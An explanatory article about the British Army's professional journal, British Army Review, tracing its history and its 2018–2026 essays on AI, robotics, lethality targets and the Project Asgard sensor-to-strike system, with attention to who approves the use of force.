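# British Army Review and its essays on AI, autonomy and future land warfare

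## What British Army Review is and how articles get into it

*British Army Review* (BAR) is the professional journal of the British Army. The Army's think tank, the Centre for Historical Analysis and Conflict Research (CHACR), compiles, edits and publishes it. Serving officers write much of it, alongside academics, retired officers and people from the defence industry. Its subjects include military history, leadership, training and equipment. Between 2018 and 2026 it also carried articles on artificial intelligence (AI), robots, and how both might change fighting on land.

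On its website, the British Army describes the journal as a forum for all matters of professional interest to the soldier, and invites articles from all ranks and from outsiders who know military affairs. In *Mobilise building momentum but 'more to be done'*, General Sir Patrick Sanders (2023) urged every rank to read it thoroughly, as exercise for the mind. He was then Chief of the General Staff, the professional head of the Army. Civilians can also read recent issues on the Army's public website, although each carries a notice that its contents are "for official use only".

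### From Slim's magazine to the 2023 relaunch

Officers first pressed for a journal in the early 1900s, after the Boer War had exposed the Army's failings. They wanted to give opinions on professional matters without the usual constraints of political neutrality, but they did not get their journal. Graham Thomas, editor of British Army Review, and Colonel Martin Todd of CHACR described this history in issue 171 (2018). They wrote that between the world wars, the military thinkers Basil Liddell Hart and J. F. C. Fuller argued largely in *The Times*, which in effect kept serving soldiers out of the debate. Thomas and Todd were tempted to link the soldiers' silence to the Army's poor performance in the first half of the Second World War, though they admitted the link was "perhaps tendentious".

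Field Marshal Sir William Slim started the *British Army Journal* in 1949, when he headed the Army as Chief of the Imperial General Staff. A New Zealand newspaper, the Chronicle (Levin), reported in *British Army's First Peacetime Journal* (1949) that it would appear monthly under the direction of the War Office. The first issue contained articles by officers and men, official statements of policy, and a summary of what was known about the atomic bomb. Slim wanted every officer and non-commissioned officer to read the journal and write for it. He called it a magazine and hoped it would sometimes be amusing. It was renamed *British Army Review* in September 1955.

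CHACR came much later. The security firm Hawki, in *Centre for Historical Analysis and Conflict Research (CHACR)*, called it "newly established" in April 2015, when it held a closed meeting of about twenty delegates to challenge the Army's thinking. Todd, CHACR's assistant head, gave the same date in issue 173 of British Army Review (2018). He wrote that the Chief of the General Staff at the time founded it to promote a "brains-based approach", meaning that the Army should seek its advantage in thinking as well as in equipment. Overseeing the journal became one of its tasks, alongside conferences, wargames and help with battlefield study tours. CHACR (2022) said its purpose was to inform the Army's decisions while challenging conventional wisdom. The defence company QinetiQ, in *Training and Simulation Research*, calls itself the Army's industry partner for the centre, a commercial tie that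 is relevant when the journal covers equipment.

Thomas was editor by the start of 2018 and still held the post in 2021, working from the Land Warfare Centre at Warminster in Wiltshire. Early in 2018 he and Todd announced a "review of the Review" and asked readers to fill in a survey. They asked whether the journal should stay in print or move online, and whether its distribution should remain limited or be opened to everyone. They wondered whether a closed journal could be challenging while an open one would have to be anodyne. They also complained that far fewer senior officers wrote for BAR than for the US Army's equivalent, *Military Review*. The editors described BAR as a quarterly, but only nine more issues followed in about three and a half years.

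CHACR relaunched the journal in spring 2023 with a new design and a new editor, Andrew Simms, a civilian with a background in journalism. In *From the Editor*, Simms promised a "renewed commitment" from the centre to the Army's intellectual development. The editorial address moved to the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, where the Army trains its officers. Issue 185 came out in autumn 2023, and issue 197, which includes *Breaching the Line* (2026), an essay that draws on the deadlock in Ukraine, came out in spring 2026. The journal thus advanced twelve issues in about two and a half years, nearly double the earlier rate.

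### Clearance, length and the disclaimer

The rules for authors barely changed across these years. An article should not normally exceed 3,000 words. Under Thomas, the ideal article was nearer 2,500 words and written in plain English, with every abbreviation spelled out, and the journal did not pay authors.

A military author must clear an article with their commanding officer (the officer in charge of a unit such as a battalion or regiment) or someone of equivalent standing. An author in an overseas command also needs clearance from its headquarters. According to its notice, the journal "assumes such clearance has taken place". The editor is then responsible for any further clearance with the Ministry of Defence (MoD). The commanding-officer rule applies only to military contributors, so a university lecturer can send an article straight to the editor.

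A disclaimer next to these rules describes BAR as an official Army publication but attributes the views in it to the individual authors and adds that these views "do not necessarily conform to official policy". In 2018 and 2021 the disclaimer also expressly covered the editors' own writing, but by autumn 2023 it no longer included that wording.

British Army Review is an official publication, but its contents are not official positions. An article may influence policy, though nobody is required to follow it. The editors keep articles separate from doctrine, which is the guidance the Army formally issues on how to fight. The autumn issue of The British Army Review (2023) listed newly released doctrine in its own section at the back.

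The disclaimer fits some authors better than others. In the same autumn issue, Major General James Bowder introduced the Land Operating Concept, the Army's 2023 statement of how it expects to fight on land. Bowder ran Army Futures, the directorate that had produced the concept, so his article was very close to official thinking, even though the views in it were formally his own.

### How much dissent the journal allows

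Under Thomas, the editors printed a notice welcoming controversy as "the lifeblood of any professional journal" of this type. The shorter notices of autumn 2023 and summer 2025 omit that line. The omission is weak evidence that the journal became less open to disagreement, since Simms used his first editor's note to ask for contributions from anyone who wanted to promote professional debate.

In his autumn 2018 editorial, Todd wrote that neither CHACR nor the chain of command censors articles for being critical. The editors do reject work that rests on "loose logic, flimsy evidence and wild assertion", and anything defamatory, as he thought any reputable publication would. He acknowledged that BAR was "still falling short" of its ambition to showcase the best British military thought, and told readers that the quality of each issue depended on what they submitted.

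Todd's denial deserves some weight because he also admitted a failure. But he was speaking for his own institution, and the clearance rule applies before an article reaches it. A captain who wants to criticise the Army's plans must first show the draft to a superior who has a say in that captain's career. Readers of the published issues can't tell how many articles were stopped at this stage, or how many were never written because officers were cautious.

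The published criticism is often blunt. Colonel Chris Coton, who worked on concepts in Army Headquarters, and Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, wrote in The British Army Review that the Army had "struggled to deliver a coherent pathway" for its own modernisation. In The British Army Review's *Carpe Momentum* (2025), CHACR's director, the retired Major General Andrew Sharpe, called the Army "hollowed-out". But in both pieces the writers complain of past failures or thin resources while supporting work the Army had already begun, which tests the journal's openness less than an attack on a serving chief's chosen plan would.

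The editors have also taken the Army's side. In issue 180 of British Army Review (2021), they disputed "on behalf of the Army" the historian Max Hastings's judgement that the Royal Navy was Britain's most successful service in the Second World War. In early 2018, Thomas and Todd listed the areas, from the technical to the ethical, in which they hoped debate would shape the Army's response, but added "perhaps excepting the political!"

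### Themed essays and general articles

Most issues open with a group of essays on one theme, and the officer responsible for the subject often introduces them. Commander Field Army, the general in charge of the Army's fighting formations, wrote the foreword to the summer issue of The British Army Review (2023), on how the Army would fight in the next few years. Lieutenant General Sir Nick Borton, commander of NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, opened the spring issue of The British Army Review (2024), on the alliance's 75th anniversary. The new Chief of the General Staff, General Sir Roly Walker, opened the summer issue of The British Army Review (2024), on faster modernisation. Lieutenant General Charlie Collins, who led the command responsible for military operations in the UK, introduced The British Army Review's *Safe home?*, on defence of the homeland. Major General Mark Purves introduced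 The British Army Review's *Defence in the Digital Age*, the issue that dealt most directly with AI and data.

The general articles follow, and they are far more mixed. In 2021, three senior officers wrote about the government's new defence plans, followed by an officer cadet on whether Covid-19 amounted to a war and then a major on robotics. In the autumn 2023 issue, a lieutenant wrote about the operational level of war and Simms interviewed a member of Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army". Occasionally the centre's own staff write most of an issue. They wrote eight of the ten pieces in *Carpe Momentum*, a special issue on how armies have exploited new technology.

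A themed essay by a general is good evidence of what the Army's leadership wants, but not that the plan it describes will work, because the author usually has a stake in it. A general article by a captain shows what people inside the Army are debating. It may describe a problem more candidly, but it doesn't commit the Army to anything.

CHACR runs several other series that are easy to confuse with the journal, including Ares & Athena, the Occasional Papers and the CHACR Digest. The 25th issue of Ares & Athena was about soldiers and machine learning, and *The BattleWeb* is one of the Occasional Papers.

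### Four terms and four questions

Authors in BAR use the vocabulary of AI loosely, and some of their disagreements shrink once the terms are clear.

Artificial intelligence is the broadest term. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence defined it as a family of technologies that enable machines to do tasks which normally need human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data how to do them. The ministry accepted in a later directive, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, that no single definition suits every use. AI need not involve a robot. One military example, from the foreword to *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), is software that helps a headquarters plan an operation faster and more rigorously.

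An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some or all of a task without a person directing each step. A supply truck that follows the vehicle in front by itself counts as one, even if soldiers choose the route and the load. In *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS)*, the Australian Army Research Centre cautions against calling a whole vehicle autonomous when only part of it works that way. It is more useful to ask which function the designers automated and how much discretion they left to the machine.

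An uncrewed system is a vehicle or aircraft with nobody aboard. The UK government's *British Army outlines battlefield of tomorrow* gives the example of computer-driven vehicles that keep troops informed of what is happening around them or carry aid to remote places. Those vehicles are also autonomous. A small drone is uncrewed but not autonomous while a soldier steers it by remote control. Reports of "drones" on a battlefield are therefore weak evidence of how much AI is in use there.

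A human-machine team consists of soldiers and AI or robotic systems that do a task together. The phrase was already central to Army planning when the British Army (2022) subtitled its approach to robotics *Generating Human-Machine Teams*. Colonel Tim Wright, a US exchange officer who led the Army's project on the subject, gave a simple example in The British Army Review of one soldier using one screen to control several machines, each with a different job. One drone might search a wood while another relays radio signals. The British Army's *Human Machine Teaming* adds that such soldiers will need digital skills and trust in the machines.

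A general's statement of intent and a major's case study are hard to compare even with shared terms, but four questions make it possible.

- What does the author want AI or autonomy for? Finding targets, planning an attack, moving ammunition and teaching officers are different jobs, and success in one proves little about the others.
- Who decides to use force? A soldier may approve each strike, or a commander may set limits in advance and let a machine act within them. Some authors leave the matter open.
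- What could go wrong? The answer may lie in a technical fault, in an enemy who jams the network, or in people who trust a machine too much or too little.
- What evidence does the author offer? A trial with troops counts for more than a forecast, and an observation from Ukraine may or may not hold for a British force that fights differently.

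## 2018 to 2023: data, robots and the first plans for a changed army

In 2018, contributors to British Army Review worried more about data than about AI. Major General Richard Semple, who had set up the Army's Information Directorate, said in issue 171 that the Army had "masses of underlying data" but held it in separate IT systems, each serving one function. He also warned that technology changed faster than the Army could buy it. Both complaints reappeared in 2023, when officers began to plan for AI.

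In "In God we Trust: Others must bring data", in issue 173 of British Army Review, Captain Michael Chapman offered staff officers a remedy that needed no new software. He told them to start from a clear question, compare any change with the size of the whole, and check whether the change was speeding up or slowing down. He used the example of irregular migration into the European Union. Donald Tusk, President of the European Council, had linked a sharp fall in arrivals in spring 2016 to an agreement with Turkey that took effect that March. In Chapman's monthly figures, the fall began in November 2015, soon after the two sides drafted the deal. He then asked why more than a fifth of the Field Army, the part that deploys and fights, was unfit to deploy, and whether anyone knew the ages, ranks and injuries of those affected.

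Chapman does not mention AI, and his example does not involve a decision to use force. He stresses the risk that analysts misunderstand what their figures represent, which he thinks is much more common than trouble from imperfect data. His evidence is a single case built on public statistics, which is enough to show that simple methods can correct a politician's account.

Official thinking on robots was already more advanced. In May 2018 the Ministry of Defence published a concept note, *Human-Machine Teaming*, which described the integration of people and machines as central to future military advantage. British Army Review followed in 2020 with "Conceptual Force (Land) 2035", written by the Army Concepts Branch for issue 177. Major Alexander Bayliss's "Innovation and RAS: A Mix of Technology and Determination" appeared in issue 180 in 2021, before the Army released its own plan for robotic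 and autonomous systems (RAS).

### Robots by 2025, 2030 and 2035

That plan came in January 2022. The British Army wanted one light brigade to have robots by 2025, in addition to its existing units. By 2030 it would build robots into the structure of its brigade combat teams, and by 2035 they would be at every level of the division. It expected robots to provide more fighting power with fewer people, speed up action, and reduce the risk to soldiers. Soldiers would at first control the machines directly, later give them tasks, and eventually only supervise machines that outperformed them.

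The Army promised that commanders would remain "wholly accountable" and that every military system would keep a "safety catch". It also ruled out autonomy at the expense of "meaningful human control". These promises are hard to reconcile with the hoped-for speed, because checking every target slows the system down and a supervisor who doesn't check has little control over it. The Army did see a related danger that operators might trust a machine too much and rely on a system they don't understand, or trust it too little to let it help.

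The Army's technical claim that algorithms were "inherently narrow" and unable to appreciate context as humans do is now outdated. It expected people to stay central to every team until that changed. ChatGPT appeared ten months later, and general-purpose models now handle context across many subjects. The case for human control of weapons therefore rests more on law, accountability and reliability than on what machines can't understand.

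Colonel Tim Wright described the effort to meet the 2025 date in the autumn 2023 issue of The British Army Review. In 2020 the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, had said that 30,000 robots could be working alongside British soldiers by 2030. Wright found scattered research projects at Army Headquarters but no system for buying robots in quantity. Normal procurement took seven to ten years at best. An army that bought phones this way, he wrote, would have fixed its requirements in 2013 and be receiving the iPhone 5 while civilians were getting the iPhone 14.

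His Human-Machine Teaming Project bought small, cheap systems several times a year and gave them to 16 Air Assault Brigade to use and, if necessary, break. The data from that use guided the next round of purchases. The project could spend up to £300 million over its life. A company called Rowden made the systems exchange data, and IBM UK managed the data they produced.

Wright expected that by April 2025 the brigade would be able to attack at 25 km instead of 8 km and defend a front of 15 km instead of 3 km. Swarms of uncrewed sensors would find targets, one-way attack drones would hit them, and AI would speed up decisions from the platoon upwards. Wright made these forecasts about a year into the project and gave no trial results to support them. He listed delivering lethal effects "with increasing levels of autonomy" among the project's aims, but didn't say who would approve a strike. His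 concerns were slow purchasing and software that could not share data.

### Fighting in 2026 with the Army that exists

A few months earlier, Major General Colin Weir, chief of staff of the Field Army, had been much less optimistic about robots. His essay in the summer 2023 issue of The British Army Review explained *How We Fight 2026*, a plan that relied only on equipment the Army already had or could realistically expect within two or three years. Weir judged that automated and uncrewed systems would probably not arrive in large enough numbers to transform the Army's approach to battle by then. "There is no easy tech solution," he wrote. His view and Wright's could both be correct, because one experimental brigade might meet its targets while the rest of the Army changed very little.

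Weir did want automation for handling data. He proposed a network that would gather information from many sensors, pick out the most important targets and pass them to rocket launchers and attack helicopters. Much of the processing would happen in the UK, so that headquarters near the front could be small and hard to find. Small drones would look for the enemy and deceive them, and one-way attack drones would add to the Army's anti-tank missiles.

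He used a working definition from the Land Warfare Centre to describe the place of human judgement. Under that definition, machines pass data to one another and people decide only at "the points of relevance". He did not say whether approving a strike is one of those points.

Weir's main worry was the enemy. Russian fighters had brought down an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, which he took as a reminder that the Army would have to fight for its targeting information. He expected it to run short of sensors and precision weapons too, and then the close battle would begin. He argued largely from history, noting that Allied bombing and French sabotage before and after D-Day stretched one SS division's journey to Normandy from five days to seventeen, yet the fighting there was still terrible. The example supports his warning that long-range strikes don't spare an army the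 close fight, but it can't show how much a modern targeting network would achieve.

Other writers in the same issue proposed more specific uses for AI. Colonel Toby Till, who commanded the Experimentation and Trials Group, wanted sensors to send automated messages to the operations officer of a battlegroup, a force built around a single battalion or regiment. The officer could then propose targets with the help of AI. Till thought money would hold this back less than process, commercial capacity and the Army's appetite for risk. Brigadier Neil Budd commanded a new brigade meant to be the Army's first reconnaissance-strike system. The brigade used an Excel spreadsheet to rank and allocate targets, and Budd proposed turning the spreadsheet's rules into AI algorithms as a first step. Exercises had tested the brigade's method of command, but he cited no trial of the AI. Lieutenant Colonel Jez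 Pattinson saw a role for AI in logistics, mainly in keeping an accurate picture of supplies across a scattered force.

Colonel Nat Haden, who commanded the Field Army Understand Group, explained why this would be difficult. He quoted a 2004 factsheet in which the Ministry of Defence promised to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, in language close to that of the 2026 plan. By 2023 most of the Army's own sensors still needed a person to enter their data by hand. Networks carried less data nearer the front, and moving information between systems with different security classifications caused further delay. The Army could not reproduce the volume and variety of real data on exercises, so it needed real data to develop software for combining it.

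Haden still expected progress because Project Zodiac, a programme to connect sensors with weapons, was due to start delivering in 2025. The Army later tried to speed up the same work through Project Asgard. But Haden's history of the problem is the best reason in these issues of the magazine to doubt any timetable for AI targeting, because AI can't choose between targets that nobody has entered into the system.

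### The Land Operating Concept

Major General James Bowder looked further ahead, into the 2030s. Defence endorsed the Land Operating Concept in June 2023, and Bowder summarised it in the autumn issue of The British Army Review under the concept's subtitle, "A New Way of Winning".

He began with the battlefield, where better sensors and precision weapons make forces easier to find and to hit at long range. Drones are spreading, and AI that finds targets and supports decisions will let armies act "at machine speed". The same changes make an army depend on data and software, which gives an enemy more to jam and hack. Phones and social media put the fighting in public view, which makes surprise harder.

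From this Bowder drew five priorities:

- fight by finding and striking the enemy at a distance, from battlegroup to corps;
- plan for survival as an operation in its own right, using towns, concealment, deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors;
- compete for control of the radio spectrum and cyberspace, and train to fight when the networks fail;
- scatter and hide supplies, since precision weapons punish concentration;
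- act faster in the contest over information.

The largest change is in how close combat and long-range strikes support each other. Armies have traditionally used the strikes to prepare the way for troops in close combat, but Bowder wanted the troops to prepare the way for the strikes more often. An advance on the ground might, for example, make the enemy switch on radars or reveal a headquarters, which long-range weapons could then destroy. The aim is to break up the enemy's fighting system from a distance and quickly exploit the confusion.

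He acknowledged that long-range strikes "will often underperform" because the enemy will fight to blind the Army's sensors and because stocks of precision weapons will run down. An enemy might also send forward more waves of troops than the Army has weapons to hit. He still considered the attempt worthwhile. He did not say who would authorise force, although that question gets harder the closer an army comes to operating at machine speed.

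Colonel Chris Coton and Jack Watling wrote that the concept drew on hundreds of historical studies, more than 20 new research papers, dozens of wargames and some physical trials. They also explained that the team needed a "convincing logic trail" to overcome resistance inside the Army. The evidence was therefore meant to win support for the concept as well as to test it, which is a reason to read it with some caution.

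### What the wargame tested

The strongest evidence came from Army Wargame 23, which Colonel Nick English and Paul Elrick, a senior analyst at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), described in the same issue of The British Army Review. More than 250 analysts and players spent 11 weeks testing a future force that used the Land Operating Concept, mainly in a European war set in 2030. Experienced players played the enemy and were free to exploit any weakness. The organisers could vary one element at a time, such as the number of drones, and see how it affected the result.

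The game was the last stage of a two-year programme that combined manual wargames with computer models. Dstl scored the evidence on five criteria, including how hard the enemy players had pressed and how far earlier games supported it. It often rated the evidence "strong", the second-highest of four grades.

Small drones at the lowest level of the force brought a significant benefit, but adding more was not enough because the force also had to destroy or blind the enemy's sensors. English and Elrick wrote that a unit can risk letting a tank get past it "but not a drone", since the drone's data can bring many other weapons down on it. They found no single investment that would defeat an equal opponent.

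They also reported that a new approach and better-chosen equipment could improve the force's performance "by an order of magnitude", or roughly tenfold. According to a footnote, the baseline was a 2018 test whose scenario was similar but "not directly comparable", which weakens the figure. The details are classified, so outsiders can't check the calculation. English and Elrick called their findings insights, not facts, and said that wargames compare options and don't predict outcomes. Their account supports drones, longer range and dispersal, but it doesn't test the AI-driven targeting that Bowder expected or address who would approve a strike.

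William F. Owen, editor of *Military Strategy Magazine*, challenged the idea that Ukraine had revealed a new kind of war. In the same issue he pointed out that Israel had used drones to locate Syrian missile sites in 1982. Commercial quadcopters could spend only about 15 minutes over a target at their maximum range, and good camouflage would defeat most of them. He believed the Army had understood the need to disperse and hide since at least 2017, when it issued a doctrine he had helped write.

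Owen was right that a lesson for a badly trained army may not apply to a better one. His dismissal of cheap drones has held up less well. Russia and Ukraine went on to use them in enormous numbers, which made up for many of the shortcomings he listed.

### "AI-ready" by April 2024

The British Army (2023) published its approach to AI that October, after most of these essays. It quoted the Land Operating Concept's prediction that AI would "transform the tempo of kill-chains", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. It also listed uses for AI across the Army, from faster targeting to predicting when vehicles will need repair. Till and Budd had already proposed more specific uses in the journal. The new paper added an Army AI Centre to take charge, set rules, give advice and choose projects.

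The Army went further than its essayists on human control. The paper said AI would support human decisions, not replace them, and repeated the Ministry of Defence's rule that "human responsibility and accountability cannot be removed". This rule makes a human accountable for a strike but leaves open whether anyone must approve each one, since a commander can be accountable for an attack that a machine carried out within limits set hours before. The Army also feared that adversaries would ignore such limits, and gave this as a reason to field its own AI quickly.

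The British Army set itself a deadline of 1 April 2024, then less than six months away, to be "AI-ready". Readiness meant basic AI knowledge in the relevant parts of the workforce, better data, access to technology, and processes for using AI safely. The Army also took five conditions from the Defence AI Strategy, the Ministry of Defence's June 2022 plan. It had to know where AI would help, have leaders and staff able to act on its results, keep collecting usable data, obtain enough computing power, and be able to build and update models quickly.

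The Army promised a framework for measuring progress but described both these conditions and success for 2030 only in qualitative terms, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether the Army is ready. It did acknowledge that many commercial AI projects fail when companies try to expand them beyond a pilot, and that earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI had ended in disappointment.

The paper came out eleven months after ChatGPT but does not discuss large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The closest it comes is a line on AI-assisted content for messages tailored to foreign audiences and others the Army wants to influence. Most of its plan concerns the data problems Semple had described six years earlier.

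## 2024: AI as a means to greater lethality

General Sir Roly Walker became Chief of the General Staff in June 2024, two months after the Army's deadline to be "AI-ready". In his speech that July, *‘Pulling the Future into the Present’, RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2024* (British Army, 2024), he announced a "bold ambition" to double the Army's fighting power within three years and triple it by 2030. According to the UK Defence Journal (2026), he later told an armoured vehicle conference that he meant double by 2027 "relative to where we were in 2024".

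AI became so important partly because major new equipment was still years away. In The British Army Review's *Accelerating Modernisation* (2024), Brigadier Mike Cornwell, head of Future Force Development, wrote that major equipment such as the Challenger 3 tank would arrive between 2027 and 2030, and that "wishful thinking" would not bring it forward. The first doubling therefore had to come mostly from things the Army could add quickly to old vehicles and guns, such as software, drones and better training.

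### What the Army would double

Walker spoke of fighting power, which he described as a combination of ideas, will and physical capability. In the journal, the target was usually lethality instead. Cornwell defined lethality more narrowly, as the Army's capacity to inflict force on the enemy, and preferred it because it describes what an army achieves rather than what goes into it.

In practical terms, Walker's target was for the Army to sense twice as far, decide in half the time, and strike at double the distance with half as many munitions. He also wanted any British land force to be able to destroy an enemy at least three times its size. He didn't explain how these measures combine into a single figure, so it is unclear whether a brigade that doubled its range but decided no faster would count as halfway to the target.

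Ministers have given little further detail about the target. In January 2025, Luke Pollard called it "a principle to guide Army modernisation" and said it was not tied to specific programmes, in a written answer to Parliament (Ministry of Defence, *Army*, 2025). In June the Strategic Defence Review raised the ambition to a tenfold increase. The Ministry of Defence (2025) then told Parliament that it tracked combat power with internal models, including classified simulations. When an MP asked in July what the baseline was, the Ministry's reply, *Army* (2025), referred back to the June answer. The public knows the base year but not the level of lethality in that year or the formula.

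*Measuring Lethality* (2026), a RUSI research paper, defines lethality as the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the rate at which it suffers it. By this definition, an army could double its lethality by halving its losses, without destroying any more targets. Under Cornwell's definition, its lethality would not increase.

Walker gave his clearest example a year after he set the target, in the British Army's *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025* (2025). A pair of attack helicopters carries enough weapons for 16 kills and fires from 16 km away. Adding two more would double the kills to 32 at the same distance. For the same money, he said, the Army could surround the original pair with drones and get more than 200 kills from over 50 km. He called this a hypothesis and planned to test it on an exercise in 2027. His figures are based on the weapons a force carries, and the result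 in battle would depend on how many got past jamming and air defences.

### Issue 189: speed and range

In his foreword to the summer 2024 issue, Walker called the technology sector, including AI, "the big bet". He wanted a network that could connect any sensor to any weapon, and he asked soldiers to think of vehicles as a way to carry software to the front line. He pointed to Ukraine, whose forces had combined old and new equipment and used machine learning to speed up targeting.

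Lieutenant Colonel Andy Seddon of the Army Strategy Branch set out the case the Army was preparing to put to the defence review. Cheap sensors and autonomous machines would watch the battlefield "on a huge scale", and AI would turn their data into faster decisions. He admitted that people had talked about this for years, but argued that the technology was now mature and affordable. He thought an enemy would quickly learn any tactic the Army repeated, so commanders would have to develop new ones with technicians.

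Cornwell gave the most precise account. He divided lethality into time, space and force. Time includes how long a force takes to get from finding a target to hitting it, and space includes the range of its weapons and the width of front it can cover. Force covers whether munitions reach and destroy their targets, and how many the Army has. A new Disruptive Technologies Office would buy four things first:

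- robots and drones for battlegroups, including armed first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera in the nose;
- AI to support decisions and targeting;
- long-range weapons such as one-way attack drones;
- high-altitude surveillance.

Cornwell wrote that the first item would raise the distance at which a battlegroup can find and strike the enemy from 3–5 km to 10–15 km. An AI system called Black Opal would more than double the speed of decisions. The Army was already testing the first three technologies with troops, but he reported no results. He also warned that there was no "tech golden bullet", partly because adversaries are advancing too. An army that doubles its 2024 lethality may gain no advantage over an enemy that does the same.

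### Issue 190: sensors, radios and data

Major General Mark Purves, the Army's Director Information, introduced the winter 2024 issue of The British Army Review. He wanted complete reconnaissance-strike systems, from the underlying data to the choice of targets, but did not mention AI by name. He listed six projects and wrote that the Army's commitment to digital innovation "sets a benchmark for military forces worldwide". Colonel Pete Brunton's account of the Army's radios in the same issue makes that claim hard to believe.

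Brunton helped run the programme for battlefield communications. The Army's main system, Bowman, entered service in 2003 and is fitted to about 17,000 land vehicles. Modern radios can switch between signal formats, called waveforms, by changing software. Bowman's British-only waveforms are built into the hardware, so the Army can't adopt one that is harder to detect, or that allies share, without replacing both the radio and the router. A licence for a modern waveform would cost about £120 million for the whole of defence, while the hardware to run it would cost billions.

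He also described how experiments can make this worse, which he called "experimental fratricide". Commanders who are tired of waiting for the main equipment programme pay for their own trials. The money comes from the same budget, so the main programme slows further, and more commanders turn to trials. Brunton still wanted experiments, provided they fed into that programme. He proposed common technical standards and gradual upgrades, starting with light forces. He concluded that investment in the network would allow the Army to double its lethality by 2027, but showed no calculation.

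Colonel Nat Haden, by then director of the ISTAR programme, wrote that the 3rd Division was using Project Zodiac, the sensor-to-weapon network he had discussed in 2023. The network uses AI to pick out important information. Project Tiquila would supply new drones for brigades, and Project Serpens would supply devices that locate enemy artillery.

Haden's doubts are more useful than his list of equipment. Zodiac can be updated every day, but a divisional headquarters uses its full range of functions only on exercise, so its operators may have only a few weeks a year to judge what needs changing. If the Army trains against a simulation instead, it risks learning to beat a computer program. Haden also rejected the assumption that digital systems need fewer people, because handling far more data may require more staff in some places. He did not expect full automation "in the foreseeable future,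 if ever".

In an article adapted from one he wrote with Jack Watling in 2023, the Army's Chief Digital and Data Officer, Brigadier Stefan Crossfield, explained why any advantage from software may be brief. Western guided rockets were devastating when Ukraine first used them. After Russia studied them, whole salvos sometimes missed because of jamming or interception. Crossfield concluded that a programme that bought "something" instead of setting up a process of constant change would probably be obsolete within weeks of deployment. He wanted software developers inside fighting units, with enough control of the data to alter their systems as the enemy adapts.

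Crossfield also wrote that AI depends on hardware that an enemy can cut off. The advanced chips it runs on can be made only with the help of a few factories in Taiwan and South Korea and one Dutch maker of machine tools. In a blockade, the Army could have AI-guided weapons for its first wave of troops but not its second.

Dave Williams, the Army's Chief Technology Officer, wrote about connecting systems from different manufacturers, which often use different data formats and encryption. He wanted AI to automate part of that work. He also recommended using open standards and having engineers test connections on virtual copies of the systems before deployment. He warned that AI would help only if the Army looked after its data.

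Williams gave more references than the other official authors in the issue, but several don't fit his claims. Note 9 names a 2023 article in *Defence Studies*, but its link has the file name of a defence concept note dated November 2020. Note 12 cites a paper on AI and system integration for a claim about what held back manoeuvre in Ukraine. Judging by their titles, he also cited a book on El Alamein for a point about the 1991 Gulf War, and a 1992 memoir, *We Were Soldiers Once… And Young*, for one about procurement during the war in Afghanistan.

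The most important note here, on using AI to share data, cites a 2023 article in issue 189, but that issue came out in 2024 and its contents page lists no such title. Because of these mismatches, readers can't take the notes as support for what Williams wrote, though the claims may still be true and the works may exist.

The table puts the four questions to the official essays in both issues.

| Author | What AI or autonomy is for | Who decides to use force | What could go wrong | Evidence |
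|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Linking sensors to weapons | Not stated | New equipment arrives too late | Ukraine's example |
| Seddon | Processing data from cheap sensors | Not stated | Enemies learn repeated tactics; money runs short | Lessons from Ukraine; no trial results |
| Cornwell | Faster decisions, longer reach | Not stated | Mistakes from buying quickly | Trials mentioned without results |
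| Purves | AI not mentioned; drones "critical" | Not stated | Threats change faster than the Army | None |
| Williams | Joining different systems | Not stated | Slow integration, poor data | History and Ukraine, with mismatched notes |
| Crossfield | Recognising objects, processing targeting data | Not stated | Countermeasures, chip shortages, stolen data | Observations from Ukraine, without references |
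| Haden | Sifting sensor data | A "relevant decision maker" | Untested assumptions, unrealistic training | Experience of the programme; he says data are lacking |
| Brunton | AI not mentioned | Not stated | Outdated radios, wasteful trials | Costs and an internal review |

Seven of the eight essays don't address who decides to use force. Haden places a person between the sensor and the weapon but doesn't say whether that person approves each strike. Andrew Simms mentions "the human in the loop" in his editor's note to issue 189, but he is making a general point about the value of soldiers.

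### From sensor to strike: Project Asgard

Asgard is the Army's attempt to build a working reconnaissance-strike system for the troops who would defend Estonia and its neighbours. It moved quickly by the standards Brunton described. Walker said in 2025 that the Army first discussed it in July 2024, decided on it in August and had companies under contract by January. Fiorenza's *British Army identifies land forces imperatives* noted that soldiers tried out parts of it on Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in May 2025.

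Haden and Walker described the parts of the system without following one strike through it. Against an enemy gun that has just fired, the parts could work together like this:

1. **Collection.** A radar detects the shells and gives the gun's likely position. A drone flies over and films it.
2. **Transmission.** Radios and other links carry the position and the pictures to Zodiac. Allies see only what their security clearance allows, because NATO and British secrets travel on separate networks.
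3. **Processing.** Zodiac adds the gun to a shared picture of the battlefield. AI separates it from less important reports, and planning software helps the headquarters prepare a strike.
4. **Decision.** An officer accepts or rejects what the software proposes.
5. **Strike.** The headquarters gives the task to a weapon within range. Walker said Asgard's one-way attack drones can hit targets more than 250 km away.

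The fourth step is the least clear. In his June 2026 conference speech (British Army, *Chief of the General Staff*, 2026), Walker described a headquarters run with agentic AI, software that carries out a series of tasks by itself, "where humans increasingly get to say yes or no". He didn't say whether they would approve or reject each target, a list of targets or a whole plan.

In 2025 he said Asgard had enabled 4 Brigade to act ten times faster and ten times further than the year before, but added that the Army had proved the idea only "to a point", with a basic version. By June 2026 the Army had also tested the system at the headquarters of a corps, a formation of two or more divisions. The test lasted three weeks beneath Trafalgar Square, with links to troops on exercise in Estonia. By his account, planning that once took a corps 72 hours could now take one hour, and a corps that used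 to attack 24 targets a day could attack ten times as many.

These figures show that AI has removed much of the delay in a headquarters, but they also make the fourth step more important. A corps has an average of one hour for each target at 24 targets a day, and six minutes at 240. Several officers could share the work, but Walker did not say how often the software picked the wrong target or how often an officer rejected its choice, so it is hard to tell whether the human check does anything. The Army Sergeant Major, John Miller, told troops in Soldier (2026) to treat AI more as a teammate than a tool, and also to "think critically" when they use it, which gets harder as the pace rises.

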